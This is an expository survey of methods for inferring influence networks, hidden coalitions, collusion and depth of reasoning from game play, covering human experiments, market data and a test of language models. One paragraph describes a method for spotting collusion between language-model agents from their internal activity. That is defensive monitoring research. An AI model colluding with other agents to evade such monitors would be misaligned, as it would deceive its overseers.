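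Gaitonde and colleagues show that learning from sequences of moves avoids this barrier. If the number of neighbours, the size of the combinations and the strength of the influences stay fixed, their algorithm needs on the order of n·log n updates in total and n²·log n computing time. The constants grow quickly with the size of the combinations, but the exponent of n does not change. The averages that Bresler and colleagues use would not be enough, because player 1 sometimes moves with player 2 and sometimes against, and the effects can cancel. The main difficulty was finding a measure that reveals links even when this happens.

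Sequences also help when some players are missing from the data. Two people who never interact may behave alike because both respond to a third person who is unobserved, and an observer with only snapshots cannot tell whether the two are linked. Gaitonde and colleagues' method still recovers the links among the observed players, because one player's switch immediately affects another only if they are linked.

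### Seeing only the changes

These algorithms assume that the observer sees every revision, including those in which the player reconsiders and keeps the same action. An online shop might see some of these, because it knows who looked at a product without buying it. Most observers see only the changes, so they can't tell whether someone who has kept the same phone for three years compared it with others every month or never thought about it.

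*Better Models and Algorithms for Learning Ising Models from Dynamics* (Gaitonde, Moitra and Mossel, 2025) gives the first efficient algorithms that need only the visible changes. These data are still informative because they show how long players wait before switching. Suppose everyone in the triangle reconsiders once a month on average. Player 1 then takes 8.4 months on average to abandon +1 if both others keep choosing +1, but two months if they keep disagreeing with each other. Waiting times are hard to interpret because other players keep changing in the meantime, and the observer does not yet know which of them matter. The visible changes are also a biased sample of all revisions, so methods that treat them as the full record can go wrong.

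For pairwise influences, Gaitonde and colleagues recover the network from an observation period of order log n times a polynomial in d, the maximum number of neighbours. This is the same dependence on n as when the observer sees every revision. Estimating the strengths of the links requires a longer period, which includes a factor of about 2^d. The algorithms also work for some other revision rules, including the Metropolis rule, which is also standard in physics. The theorems still assume that players revise one at a time, reconsider equally often on average, and influence each other equally in both directions. The last assumption excludes the chain, the star and the ring, in which influence runs only one way.

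## Recovering hidden coalitions when members make mistakes

Drivers on ride-hailing platforms have sometimes logged off together to create a shortage, then returned once fares surged. The platform can see which drivers logged off, but not which of them had agreed to do so. Members of a coalition treat one another's payoffs as their own, and a suitable game can reveal this through their choices. A network of influence would not identify the members, because it shows only whose actions affect whose payoffs.

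Xu, Ling and Fang (2023), in *Learning Coalition Structures with Games*, study an observer who designs the games. The payoffs are therefore known, and what remains to be learned is who adds theirs together. Every agent belongs to exactly one coalition, possibly alone, and the observer wants to recover the whole division. (Coalition structure generation, the subject of *Sparse Probabilistic Coalition Structure Generation* (2026), is a different problem, in which a planner looks for the most productive way to divide agents into teams.)

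### Testing one pair, then many at once

The basic test is a prisoner's dilemma between two agents, x and y, with x's payoff first in each cell:

| | y cooperates | y defects |
|---|---|---|
| x cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| x defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The observer proposes that x and y both defect, then watches whether either departs from the proposal. An agent who cared only about their own payoff would lose 1 by cooperating alone, but partners who both cooperate raise their joint payoff from 2 to 6. If nobody makes mistakes, a departure therefore means that x and y are partners.

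With 100 agents there are 4,950 pairs, but the observer can test many of them in one game. The agents play several dilemmas simultaneously and collect the sum of their payoffs. Someone departs from the proposal if and only if at least one tested pair are partners. The observer can therefore pair agent 1 with each member of a set to learn whether agent 1 has any partner in that set.

Xu, Ling and Fang's algorithm, Iterative Grouping, uses such pools to find partners by binary search. Suppose the true coalitions are {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6} and {5}. The observer pairs agent 1 with everyone else and sees a departure. Pairing it with agents 2 and 3, then with agent 2 alone, also produces departures, so the observer groups 1 and 2. The next two pools, {3, 4, 5, 6} and {3, 4}, produce departures too. Agent 3 alone produces none, so the partner must be agent 4. A last pool, {3, 5, 6}, produces no departure,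 which completes the coalition after seven games. If the observer then leaves out the agents already placed, sorting the other three takes two more games.

Each successful search merges two groups, so there can be at most n − 1 of them. A search takes an opening game and at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ halvings, and each agent needs one closing game to confirm that no partners are left. The total is at most

(n − 1)(⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1) + n,

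which Xu, Ling and Fang round up to n log₂ n + 3n. For 100 agents the two expressions give 892 and 964 games.

A counting argument gives a limit on how much any other method could improve on Iterative Grouping. After t yes-or-no answers, an observer can distinguish at most 2ᵗ coalition structures. Six agents can form 203 structures, so the observer needs at least eight answers in the worst case. A hundred agents can form about 4.8 × 10¹¹⁵, which requires at least 385 answers. This minimum grows like n log₂ n for large n, so no algorithm can improve on the leading term of Iterative Grouping. For 100 agents, though, another method might need only half as many games.

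### Auctions

An observer who runs an advertising platform can't make bidders play prisoner's dilemmas, so Xu, Ling and Fang adapt the method to auctions. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid or a personal reserve price, whichever is higher, and may refuse the item at that price. The observer sets the reserves and knows, but can't control, what each item is worth to each bidder.

Suppose an item is worth 0.9 to agent 1 and at most 0.7 to anyone else. To test whether agent 1 has a partner in some set of agents, the observer gives the members of the set a reserve price of 0.7 and everyone else, including agent 1, a reserve price of 0.9. If all bid their true values, agent 1 wins and gains nothing. But a partner in the set could win the item for 0.7 and give it to agent 1, and the coalition would gain 0.2.

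Each auction can test only the agent who values the item most, so the algorithm runs several binary searches at once and advances whichever one the item allows. If values are uniformly random, the expected number of auctions is at most about 4.16·n·log₂ n for large n. In simulations with 1,000 agents and a random number of coalitions, half of the runs finished within about 16,100 auctions and 99% within about 19,500. The theoretical guarantee for 99% confidence is much higher, at 4.1 million auctions, because its proof uses a very loose inequality.

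The reported numbers of auctions for 1,000 agents without coalitions look too low. Such a run ends once every agent has had the highest valuation for at least one item, and the paper reports that 99% of runs end within 7,915 auctions. The standard coupon-collector formula gives only a 69% chance of finishing by then.

### Seeing who departs

An observer who sees which agents deviate can learn much faster. *Deviate or Not* (Xu, Feng and Fang, 2024) uses a one-sided dilemma in which only agent j has a choice: j can give up 1 so that agent i receives 2. Agent j does this only if the two are in the same coalition, because the coalition then gains 1 overall.

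Their algorithm searches for the lowest-numbered member of each agent's coalition, for all agents at once. Suppose four agents form the coalitions {1, 4} and {2, 3}. In the first game, every agent can give up some of its own payoff to benefit any lower-numbered agent, and agents 3 and 4 depart. In the second, 3 and 4 can benefit only agent 1, and only agent 4 departs. Agent 4 therefore belongs with 1, and 3 with 2. The algorithm needs at most log₂ n + 2 rounds, which is eight for 100 agents. Any algorithm needs at least four rounds for 100 agents by the counting argument, since each round gives at most n yes-or-no answers.

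The method also works with road networks. Suppose one driver has to use a road whose cost to each user equals the number of drivers on it. A second driver can join at a cost of 2 or take an empty road at a cost of 2.5. A stranger joins, but a partner takes the empty road because that lowers the pair's total cost from 4 to 3.5.

Other restrictions on the games slow the observer down. If each agent can interact with at most d others per game, learning the structure takes at least (n − 1)/d rounds, because the observer cannot tell whether two agents are partners if they never interact. In auctions, a coalition needs only one of its members to bid, so each auction exposes at most one partner per coalition. Learning the structure then takes at most (1 + log₂ n)(1 + c) + 1 rounds, where c is the size of the largest coalition, or about 47 rounds for 100 agents in coalitions of up to five.

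### Wrong answers at a fixed rate

Both papers assume rational agents and leave bounded rationality to future work. There appears to be no published extension to agents who make mistakes, so the numbers in the rest of this discussion of designed games are calculations that combine the two papers' games with standard noise models and results on noisy searching.

Suppose each game in Iterative Grouping gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, independently. Of the 964 games for 100 agents, about 193 would mislead the observer, and a single wrong merger is permanent. The simplest remedy is to play each game r times and take the majority answer. To be 95% sure of the whole structure, it is enough that each majority is wrong with probability at most 0.05/964, or about one in 19,000. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far averages stray, guarantees this if

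exp(−2r·(0.5 − 0.2)²) ≤ 0.05/964,

which gives r = 55 and about 53,000 games in total. A sharper bound that Teo and Scarlett (2021), in *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search*, use for the same purpose gives 45 repetitions. The exact binomial probabilities show that 35 are enough, for a total of about 34,000 games.

Majority voting uses more questions than necessary because the observer must be nearly certain of each halving before moving on to the next. In a noisy binary search, the observer instead keeps a weight on each candidate, asks a question that splits the total weight roughly in half, and shifts weight toward the candidates that fit the answer, so later answers can correct earlier ones. An answer that is wrong 20% of the time carries 0.278 bits of information, so a search among 100 candidates takes about log₂ 100 / 0.278 = 24 questions, plus smaller terms that depend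 on the required confidence. Majority voting takes 245 questions, with 35 repetitions for each of seven halvings.

Teo and Scarlett apply this to group testing, where a laboratory mixes many samples and tests the mixture to find the few infected ones. One of their algorithms runs quick, fairly unreliable searches and repeats tests many times only to confirm each suspected sample. For 100 agents, a similar scheme would need up to 199 searches, 99 that find a partner and 100 that find none. With 27 repetitions to confirm each result, the total is around 10,000 games, again leaving out the smaller terms.

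The theoretical minimum is much lower. For this kind of noise, *Group Testing with General Correlation Using Hypergraphs* (2024) gives the bound as the bits of uncertainty about the unknown divided by the bits of information per answer. If all coalition structures are equally likely, the bound is 384/0.278, or about 1,400 games.

Computer scientists have studied the problem of recovering groups by testing only pairs when some answers are wrong. In *Clustering with Noisy Queries*, Mazumdar and Saha (2017) ask how many questions of the form "are these two in the same group?" are necessary when each answer is wrong with a fixed probability, and give algorithms that come close to the minimum. *Error-Tolerant Exact Query Learning of Finite Set Partitions with Same-Cluster Oracle* (2023) instead assumes a limit on the total number of wrong answers, which makes it possible to recover the groups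 with certainty.

### Pooled games multiply mistakes

A fixed error rate suits a laboratory, which measures a mixture once, no matter how many samples it contains. *Noisy Linear Group Testing* (Hintze, Krieg and colleagues, 2024), for example, allows both false positives and false negatives, each with a constant probability. In a pooled game, each agent decides separately and any of them can make a mistake, so false alarms become more common as the pool grows.

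In the one-sided dilemma, a player with no partner gets −1 from paying and 0 from not paying, so a logit player with λ = 1 pays by mistake with probability 1/(1 + exp(1)), or 27%. If an observer sees only whether anyone in a pool of k such players pays, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.73ᵏ. The table shows this chance for the original payoffs and for larger ones.

| Tests in the pool | Original payoffs | Payoffs × 5 | Payoffs × 10 |
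|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 5 | 79% | 3.3% | 0.02% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 13% | 0.09% |
| 99 | Nearly 100% | 49% | 0.4% |

The results are the same if one agent makes all k decisions, as in Xu, Feng and Fang's algorithm, because a logit choice among combinations of actions with additive payoffs is equivalent to a separate logit choice for each decision. False alarms are more common in the original dilemma because both agents can make mistakes. Even a single pair gives a false alarm 47% of the time if each agent expects the other to defect.

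With the original payoffs, pooling makes the observer's task harder. A pool of 20 produces a departure 99.8% of the time if it contains no partner and 99.9% of the time if it contains one, so telling the two cases apart would take several thousand games. For a single pair, the departure rate is 27% without a partner and 73% with one, because a partner gains 1 by paying. Eleven games are enough to distinguish these rates with 95% reliability, so testing all 20 pairs separately would take 220 games.

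Higher payoffs solve the problem if λ stays the same. To keep the chance of a false alarm in a pool of k below α, λ times the payoff lost through a mistake must be at least about log(k/α), so payoffs need to grow only slowly with the size of the pool. Multiplying the payoffs by 15 would make all 964 games of Iterative Grouping give the correct result with more than 95% probability, without any repetition.

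Raising the stakes reduces false alarms only if players make fewer errors as the stakes rise. Players who err 1% of the time regardless of the stakes would produce a false alarm in 63% of pools of 99. Raising the stakes also doesn't help if players' λ falls in proportion as payoffs rise, because their error rate then stays the same. In the Laury and Holt experiment, larger stakes did not make choices less variable, which is a reason to check whether errors become rarer before relying on this.

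Recording every decision separately works even at low stakes. The observers in the two papers see whether someone departs from the proposal, but not in which of the pooled dilemmas. If they could see each decision, a single game covering all 4,950 pairs would reveal the coalitions of rational agents. For logit agents with λ = 1 and the original payoffs, a majority count over about 75 rounds would classify all the pairs correctly with 95% probability. But the highest-numbered agent would face 99 decisions per round, and people who are tired or bored may not keep the same λ throughout.

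In Xu, Ling and Fang's auctions, the observer can't increase a coalition's gain from deviating, because that gain is the difference between the two highest values. With 100 agents and uniform values between 0 and 1, the difference averages about 0.01. At λ = 8, a coalition choosing between truthful bids and the profitable deviation would then deviate only 52% of the time. The observer could wait for items with a larger difference, but the difference exceeds 0.05 in only about one in 170 auctions.

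Bidders without partners are even harder to interpret. Their reserves are so high that they gain nothing from winning, and they can refuse the item, so every bid earns them 0. The theorem assumes that they bid truthfully when they are indifferent, but an indifferent logit player would choose among all possible bids at random, whatever λ is. Multiplying the payoffs by ten would not change that, because they would still be 0. Xu, Feng and Fang's observer sets the values and can make a coalition's gain as large as the observer likes, but a bidder without partners still loses nothing by deviating alone from the proposal.

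### What repetition cannot fix

Majority voting removes errors that vary from one game to the next, but it does not help if an agent departs from the proposal every time for a reason unrelated to coalitions.

Altruism is one such reason. Suppose an agent values a stranger's payoff at a fraction w of their own. In the original dilemma, cooperating with a defector is worth 5w to this agent and defecting is worth 1 + w, so the agent cooperates if w is above 1/4. One such altruist would lead Iterative Grouping to put all the agents into a single coalition, because every other agent would appear to be the altruist's partner. The one-sided dilemma limits the error to wrongly merging the altruist's coalition with agent 1's. An altruist with w above 1/2 would give up some of their own payoff to benefit anyone, so the search for their lowest-numbered partner would always end at agent 1.

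An observer can design the game to screen out moderate altruists. If the gift is worth 1.2 to its recipient and the giver still loses 1, a partner gives, but an altruist gives only if w is above 0.83. But the partner's net gain falls from 1 to 0.2, so the stakes must be five times as high to keep partners' errors as rare as before.

Altruism towards particular people is harder to distinguish from collusion. Two friends who each value the other's payoff as much as their own will play exactly like a coalition, whether or not they have an agreement. A platform that wants to predict their behaviour can treat them as a coalition, but a regulator who has to prove an agreement needs other evidence. Running the one-sided test in both directions would at least show whether the generosity is mutual.

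A shared bias can also look like collusion. Agents who misread the instructions, for example, may depart from every proposal. A control game in which an agent can give up 1 and nobody benefits would identify such agents, since coalition members have no reason to give up anything there either. Repeating a game can create false evidence of a coalition, because strangers who expect to meet again may cooperate, hoping to get something back. Agents who know about the test can also refuse gifts to hide their coalition. Both papers also leave this problem to future work.

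When the players are AI programs, an observer may be able to examine their internal activity as well as their moves. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) presents a method that looks for concepts shared by two language-model agents but not by the others. Without labelled examples of collusion, the method retained 85% of the advantage over chance that trained detectors achieved on one set of scenarios. The method has to assume that honest agents are interchangeable, with the same underlying model and role. Two honest agents that share a trait would violate this assumption, just as two altruists violate the assumptions behind the dilemma.

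### Detecting collusion in ordinary play

A poker site or a market regulator usually has to detect collusion in games that it did not design for that purpose. One approach is to look for players whose actions are related. Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one player's action reduces uncertainty about another's. In their experiments, this method detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and they extended it to poker.

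Players' actions can be related without collusion. In the running example, two myopic players with λ = 8 who respond independently to the same opponent both mirror the opponent's last move, so their actions share more than 0.9 bits of information out of a possible 1. An observer can remove this effect by measuring mutual information separately for each possible last move by the opponent, but only if they can see the opponent's moves.

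Another approach is to estimate what each move was worth to each player and see who benefits. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) estimates how much each player can expect to win at every point in a game if everyone uses a fixed reference strategy from then on. The change in these estimates after each action shows how it affected every player. In the paper's example, A's actions raise B's expected winnings by 8 and lower A's by 3 and C's by 5, while B's actions raise A's by 13 and lower B's by 6 and C's by 7.

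They turn these effects into two scores for each pair. Total impact is the sum of the effects that the two players' actions had on themselves and each other, here −3 + 8 + 13 − 6 = 12. Marginal impact compares how each player treats the other with how each treats everyone else. A helped B by 8 and hurt C by 5, a difference of 13. B's difference is 20, so the pair's score is 33. Both scores can be computed without describing what collusion looks like in poker.

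Mazrooei and colleagues tested the scores on 14 programs playing a simplified three-player poker. Two pairs, one strong and one weak, were colluders that weighted each other's winnings at 0.9 of their own, which is formally the same as selective altruism. Others were accidental colluders, designed to imitate poor players, that played as if they were colluding with whoever sat on their right, or on their left. The next table lists the highest-scoring pairs when one of the two reference strategies is used, with scores in thousandths of a big blind (the game's basic compulsory bet) per hand.

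| Pair | Total impact | Marginal impact |
|---|---|---|
| Strong colluders | 101 | 109 |
| Weak colluders | 39 | 45 |
| Strong and weak accidental colluders (right) | 38 | 120 |
| Strong accidental colluders (left and right) | 35 | 22 |
| Next highest pair | 9 | 5 |

The method found the weak colluders even though they lost money overall, so a search for suspicious winners would have missed them. But with a margin of error of about 15, total impact couldn't distinguish them from the accidental colluders, and marginal impact ranked an accidental pair first. More hands would narrow the margin without changing how these players behave. Mazrooei and colleagues present the scores as a way to choose whom to investigate, not as proof. Comparing seating arrangements might help separate the two groups, since colluders favour their partner in any seat, while accidental colluders favour whoever is in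 a particular seat.

The first results used a million hands for each group of three players. The colluders still stood out with 100,000 hands per group, and Mazrooei and colleagues note that online professionals often play more than 400,000 hands a year. However, each pair's score was an average over the 12 groups that contained both players, so it drew on 1.2 million hands that the two had played together. A real poker site would rarely have that many hands for any pair.

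Courthoud's *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* proposes a test that retrains pricing algorithms and gives a distinctive result only if they have been colluding. A regulator may not be able to retrain a firm's software, so Courthoud also develops a version of the test that uses only observational data from a single algorithm.

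## Experiments and market data on how many steps ahead players reason

An observer who can design the game can test both how deeply players reason and whom they are loyal to by choosing payoffs that make different kinds of player act differently. Firms that enter a market or bid in an auction play games that were not designed for such tests, so economists need outside information to work out how far ahead the firms think.

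### When one choice reveals a level

A single choice reveals a player's level only if every level chooses a different action, and in the simple bargaining game levels 0 and 2 make the same claim. Zhang and Sarkar fixed this by changing the payoffs for incompatible claims. Two players each demand a number from 1 to 20, and if the demands add up to more than 20, the player with the smaller demand still earns 80% of it. A player who expects a demand of 15 could settle for 5, but demanding 14 earns 0.8 × 14 = 11.2. Successive levels therefore demand 20, 19, 18 and so on down to 11. Against a demand of 11, undercutting earns 8 and settling earns 9, so level 10 demands 9. Level 11 would demand 11 again, since some repetition is unavoidable when the number of actions is limited.

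In the five-player ring game Ring 11–20, levels 0 to 9 each make a different choice, but level 10 names 20 again. The choices fall from 20 at level 0 to 17, 14 and 11, then jump to 18 at level 4. A player who expects both neighbours to name 11 would earn 8 + 10 = 18 by undercutting them with 8, 20 by naming 20, and 18 + 3 = 21 by naming 18. The jump helps to identify players who continue the pattern without working out the best reply, because they would name 8 at level 4, and no level chooses 8.

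Inferring a player's level from a choice requires an assumption about what level 0 does, and a wrong assumption can give the wrong level. If level 0 names 20, a choice of 17 indicates level 1. If level 0 names 19, levels 0 to 4 name 19, 16, 13, 20 and 17, so the same choice indicates level 4. If level 0 picks a number at random, the bonuses are too unlikely to matter, so level 1 names 20 and level 2 names 17. Experimenters have dealt with this problem by collecting enough choices from each person to test the assumption, and by designing games that don't need it.

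### Fingerprints in guessing games

The beauty contest cannot distinguish level-k reasoning from other ways of thinking. A level-2 player in the two-thirds version names about 22. Another player might rule out every number above 67, which can never be two-thirds of the average, and assume the others choose at random from the rest. That player expects an average of about 33 and also names 22.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, avoided such coincidences by varying the rules. Each of two players has a lower limit, an upper limit and a target, and these differ between players and between games. A player earns more the closer their guess is to their own target times the partner's guess. Suppose a player has limits of 100 and 500 and a target of 0.7, and the partner has limits of 300 and 900 and a target of 1.5. The table shows what different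 types would guess.

| Type | What the player expects from the partner | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Anything from 300 to 900, averaging 600 | 420 |
| Level 2 | 450, the partner's level-1 guess | 315 |
| Level 3 | 630, the partner's level-2 guess | 441 |
| Rules out dominated guesses once | Anything from 300 to 750, averaging 525 | 367.5 |
| Equilibrium | 750 | 500 (the upper limit) |

Each of the 88 subjects played 16 such games, with a new partner each time and no feedback, so they had little chance to learn. Each game allowed between 200 and 800 whole-number guesses. Even so, 43 subjects matched the exact guess of one type in at least seven games: 20 matched level 1, 12 level 2, three level 3 and eight equilibrium. This is very unlikely to happen by accident, and a subject who was confused or wanted to help the partner would be unlikely to choose the level-1 number repeatedly. The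 matches also support the assumption about level 0, since a level-1 player who imagined a different level 0 would have made different guesses.

The other 45 subjects are harder to classify. Most of them rarely made dominated guesses, so they seem to have understood the games, but they did not follow any of the types closely. A statistical model that has to assign everyone to a type will still assign one to each of these subjects. To check for unreliable assignments, Costa-Gomes and Crawford treated each subject's 16 guesses as an extra type and tested whether it explained anyone else's guesses better than the standard types did. The results cast doubt on all but one of the level-3 classifications.

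The experimenters also hid the limits and targets behind boxes on the screen and recorded which boxes each subject opened. A level-1 player needs only their own target and the partner's limits, while a level-2 player must also look up their own limits and the partner's target. Costa-Gomes and Crawford could reliably classify 55 of the 88 subjects from their guesses and searches, including 29 at level 1, 14 at level 2 and 10 at equilibrium.

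### Ring games and the exclusion restriction

Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, used games that require no assumption about level 0. In a four-player ring game, each player's payoff depends on their own action and the next player's, and player 1 comes after player 4. Player 4 has one action that is best whatever player 1 does.

Each subject plays two such games in all four positions. The games differ only in player 4's payoffs, which make one action best in the first game and another in the second. A rational subject in position 4 switches between them. In position 3, the subject's own payoffs are the same in both games, so the only reason to switch is that the subject expects player 4 to switch. A subject who switches correctly in position 3 is therefore rational and believes that others are rational. Switching in position 2 takes one more step of reasoning, and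 switching in position 1 takes two more.

This inference relies on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that players ignore changes in payoffs beyond their depth of reasoning. A subject in position 3 who doesn't think about player 4's incentives may expect anything from player 4, as long as they expect the same thing in both games. Kneeland found that 93% of subjects were rational, 71% also believed that others were rational, 44% also believed that others held this belief, and 22% reasoned at least one step further. These groups are nested, so 22% of subjects stopped at the first order, 27% at the second and 22% at the third.

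One threat to the exclusion restriction is that subjects choose inconsistently. Wooyoung Lim and Siyang Xiong had subjects play the ring games several times and found that up to 77% of them changed their action at least once when nothing in the game had changed. A switch between Kneeland's two games could therefore be noise, but a subject who picked at random among three actions would make the right pair of choices in a given position only one time in nine. Another objection comes from Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta's theory that people think harder when they have more to gain from it. If so, changing player 4's payoffs might change the depth of reasoning that the experimenter is trying to measure.

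### The same person at different levels

If depth of reasoning is a stable trait, a person should reach about the same level in different games. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2019), in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games*, tested this with 229 engineering students in Madrid. Each student played four kinds of games: ring games, two-player games with four actions each, beauty contests, and a new kind called e-ring games. No student was at the same level in all four, and only 14% stayed within two adjacent levels.

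The students' relative positions were not much more stable. Only 29% of all possible pairs of students kept a consistent order, with the same student's level at least as high as the other's in every kind of game. The correlation between levels in ring games and in the two-thirds beauty contest was 0.09. The highest correlation, 0.67, was between two beauty contests that differed only in the fraction of the average.

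Some of this instability comes from the method of classification. Kneeland's exclusion restriction can be applied only to ring games and e-ring games. To compare all four kinds of game, Cerigioni and colleagues gave each student the highest order of rationality consistent with their choices. In the two-thirds beauty contest, a first-order rational player names at most 67, a second-order player at most 44, a third-order player at most 30 and a fourth-order player at most 20. Someone who names 22 is therefore classified as third-order, although a level-2 player would name the same number, and someone who names 19 because it is their birthday is classified as fourth-order. Many students who gave low numbers explained them as lucky numbers, birth dates or ages. When the fraction is one third, fewer lucky numbers qualify as high-order choices, since the limit for the fourth order is 1.2.

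Cerigioni and colleagues suspect that ring games have the opposite problem and lead people to think in steps, because each player has to consider exactly one other player. In their e-ring games, two players receive messages, and each player's payoffs depend on how many they have received. Most players can narrow the opponent's number of messages only to two possibilities, so they have to consider two versions of the opponent and can no longer follow a single chain of reasoning through the payoffs.

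The evidence for this suspicion is suggestive. Among 36 students who reached at most the first order in the two-player games and the one-third beauty contest, six reached the fourth order in ring games and none did in e-ring games. Students also reached higher levels in e-ring games when they had already played the ring games, perhaps because they had learned how to think about the problem. Of the games, levels in e-ring games correlated most strongly with university entrance scores, though still weakly (0.24). The e-ring games are also harder to understand, so a low level in them could partly reflect trouble with the instructions.

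### Ability or beliefs

A person may reason only one step ahead because they can't go further or because they think the opponent won't. An experimenter can separate these explanations by fixing what the person believes about the opponent. In an experiment at National Taiwan University, 293 students played ring games and two-person guessing games against computers. The experimenters told them that the computers tried to earn as much as possible, believed that everyone else did too, and believed that everyone believed this about them. In the other half of the experiment, the students played against choices that other students had made against the computers.

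The students reasoned further against the computers. In the guessing games, 30% reached the fourth order, compared with 16% against recorded human choices. Some apparently shallow reasoning therefore reflects a low opinion of other people's reasoning. But even against the computers, about 70% of the students failed to reach the third order in both kinds of game, so beliefs cannot be the whole explanation. A 2021 experiment by Jin, which used ring games with sequential moves, also found that some players were limited by their beliefs and others by their ability, with ability limiting about half of the second- and third-order players.

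Students' levels were also steadier across games when they played against the computers. About 38% reached the same order in both kinds of game, and the experimenters could reject the hypothesis that the two levels were unrelated, which they could not do for play against human choices. This suggests that students' changing opinions of their opponents caused part of the instability that Cerigioni and colleagues found. However, the students whose levels stayed constant were concentrated at the extremes. Nearly half of them were fourth-order in both games, while most students who were second-order in the ring games dropped to first-order in the guessing games. The instructions may also have affected the results directly, since explaining what the computers believe about other players' beliefs could teach some students to reason in steps and confuse others.

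An experimenter can ask players about their beliefs instead of fixing those beliefs. In the experiment behind *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, 394 students at Purdue University played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each game had a 75% chance of continuing after every round. Before each game, the students chose one of ten strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move. In the first and last games, they also stated how likely they thought each strategy was to be chosen, and earned more for accurate answers.

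When the reward for mutual cooperation is low, choices alone cannot distinguish a level-1 player from a level-2 player. Both always defect, because that is the best response to an opponent who picks one of the ten strategies at random and also to one who always defects. But the level-1 player reports a 10% chance for every strategy, while the level-2 player expects the opponent to always defect. Another student who always defected put half the probability on permanent defection and half on a strategy that punishes each defection twice. These beliefs fit neither level, so the study leaves that student unclassified.

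Almost no students fit a level exactly, so the study allows some error, measured as a share of the best possible payoff. Almost all students would fit both levels if the permitted error were large enough, so the study sets it at the value that assigns the most students to exactly one level. With that value, about 11% in the first game, 15% of students were level 1, 20% were level 2, 35% fitted both and 31% fitted neither. By the last game, the share at level 1 had fallen to 8% and the share at level 2 had risen to 33%. Students with higher scores on a test of abstract reasoning were more likely to be level 2 than level 1.

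Stated beliefs show what a player expects but not why. A student who gives each of ten strategies a 10% chance may have imagined a random opponent or may have had no opinion. By the last game, a student who expects defection may have worked out that it is a sensible reply to random play, or may remember how 24 earlier opponents played. The increase in level-2 play could therefore reflect learning from experience without any deeper reasoning. The students do seem to have believed what they reported, because about half chose a first strategy that earned at least 95% of the best possible payoff given those beliefs.

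### Depth of reasoning in language models

Programs can play far more trials than students, and an experimenter can specify their opponents exactly. In August 2026, Zhang and Sarkar tested four language models in games where players at each level from 0 to at least 9 choose a different action. The models played the repaired bargaining game, Ring 11–20, an all-pay auction (in which both bidders pay their bids) and an undercutting game. In the undercutting game, each of two players names a number from 50 to 70 and earns that number, plus 24 if it is exactly 2 less than the opponent's or 8 if it is exactly 1 less.

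In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level, and the model had to play one level higher. In the other, the model had to infer the level from 30 of the opponent's past actions, which it could look up. These actions came from a logit response to the level below, with λ equal to 1, 3 or 10 on payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model chose exactly the action the study counts as correct. The first number in each cell is for prompts that described the level, and the second is for past actions at λ = 10.

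| Model | Undercutting | All-pay auction | Bargaining | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 / 81 | 54 / 14 | 49 / 2 | 41 / 61 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91 / 91 | 93 / 10 | 84 / 1 | 86 / 64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89 / 90 | 88 / 14 | 88 / 3 | 71 / 66 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 90 / 81 | 91 / 18 | 87 / 1 | 87 / 55 |

When the prompt gave the opponent's level, three of the models answered correctly in most trials, even for opponents as deep as level 9. In three of the games, they could have found the answer by repeating the first step of the sequence, but in Ring 11–20 this shortcut fails from level 4 onwards, and they still scored between 71% and 87%. Level 9 is far beyond the three or four steps that human subjects usually manage. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the prompt gave the models both the level-0 action and the number of steps to take. The test therefore measures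 whether a model can carry out a long chain of best replies, not how many steps it would take without being told.

When the correct level was above 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually chose one level too low. Its written reasoning contained correct best replies but stopped too early. The prompts also change at exactly this point, from describing the opponent's reasoning in words to stating a level number. Sonnet may have read "Level 5" as the level to play instead of the level to beat. If so, its error is weak evidence of how deeply it can reason.

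How much the 30 past actions reveal depends heavily on λ. In the undercutting game, a level-1 opponent names 68 most often: by the logit formula, about 3 times in 30 at λ = 1, 9 at λ = 3 and 29 at λ = 10. The records are still quite informative at λ = 3, since the next most common number would appear only about 3 times. But the models' accuracy fell at both λ = 1 and λ = 3, and the levels implied by their stated beliefs no longer matched those implied by their actions.

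At λ = 10, the opponent's level is easy to recover, yet accuracy was very low in the auction and the bargaining game. The scoring may explain much of this. It counts only the best reply to the opponent's most likely action as correct, but the prompts describe a player who wants the highest payoff. Because the opponent still makes mistakes, another action can earn more. In the bargaining game, a level-1 opponent demands 19 only 41% of the time and almost always demands less otherwise. Demanding 18, which is scored as correct, would earn 5.9 on average against this opponent, while demanding 15 would earn 10.5. In the auction, a bid of 2 is scored as correct against a level-1 opponent and earns 7.4, while a bid of 3 earns 8.1.

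The models may have been responding sensibly to the whole record. In the auction, between 78% and 90% of their bids were within one level of the scored answer, as one would expect from players who bid slightly more to beat an erratic rival. In the undercutting game, the scored answer against a level-9 opponent is 50, which earns about 68 on average, while naming 70 guarantees 70. The models named 70 in 64 of 80 such trials. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back to level-0 play, but it earns more than the answer they count as correct. A fairer test would score each action by its expected payoff against the opponent's actual probabilities.

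### Firms entering markets and bidding for power

In a market, the observer doesn't know the companies' payoffs. A company that enters a crowded market may have failed to foresee its competitors, or it may have costs low enough to profit despite them. Goldfarb and Xiao (2011), in *Who Thinks about the Competition?*, tried to separate these explanations using information about the managers.

A 1996 law opened local telephone service in the United States to competition, and new companies had to choose which cities to enter. Many chose the same ones and lost money. Goldfarb and Xiao studied 234 markets with between 100,000 and a million people. They observed which firms had a licence to operate in each state, and so which could have entered a market but didn't. Chief executives who had more experience, a degree in economics or business, or an undergraduate education at a highly selective college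 tended to enter markets with fewer competitors.

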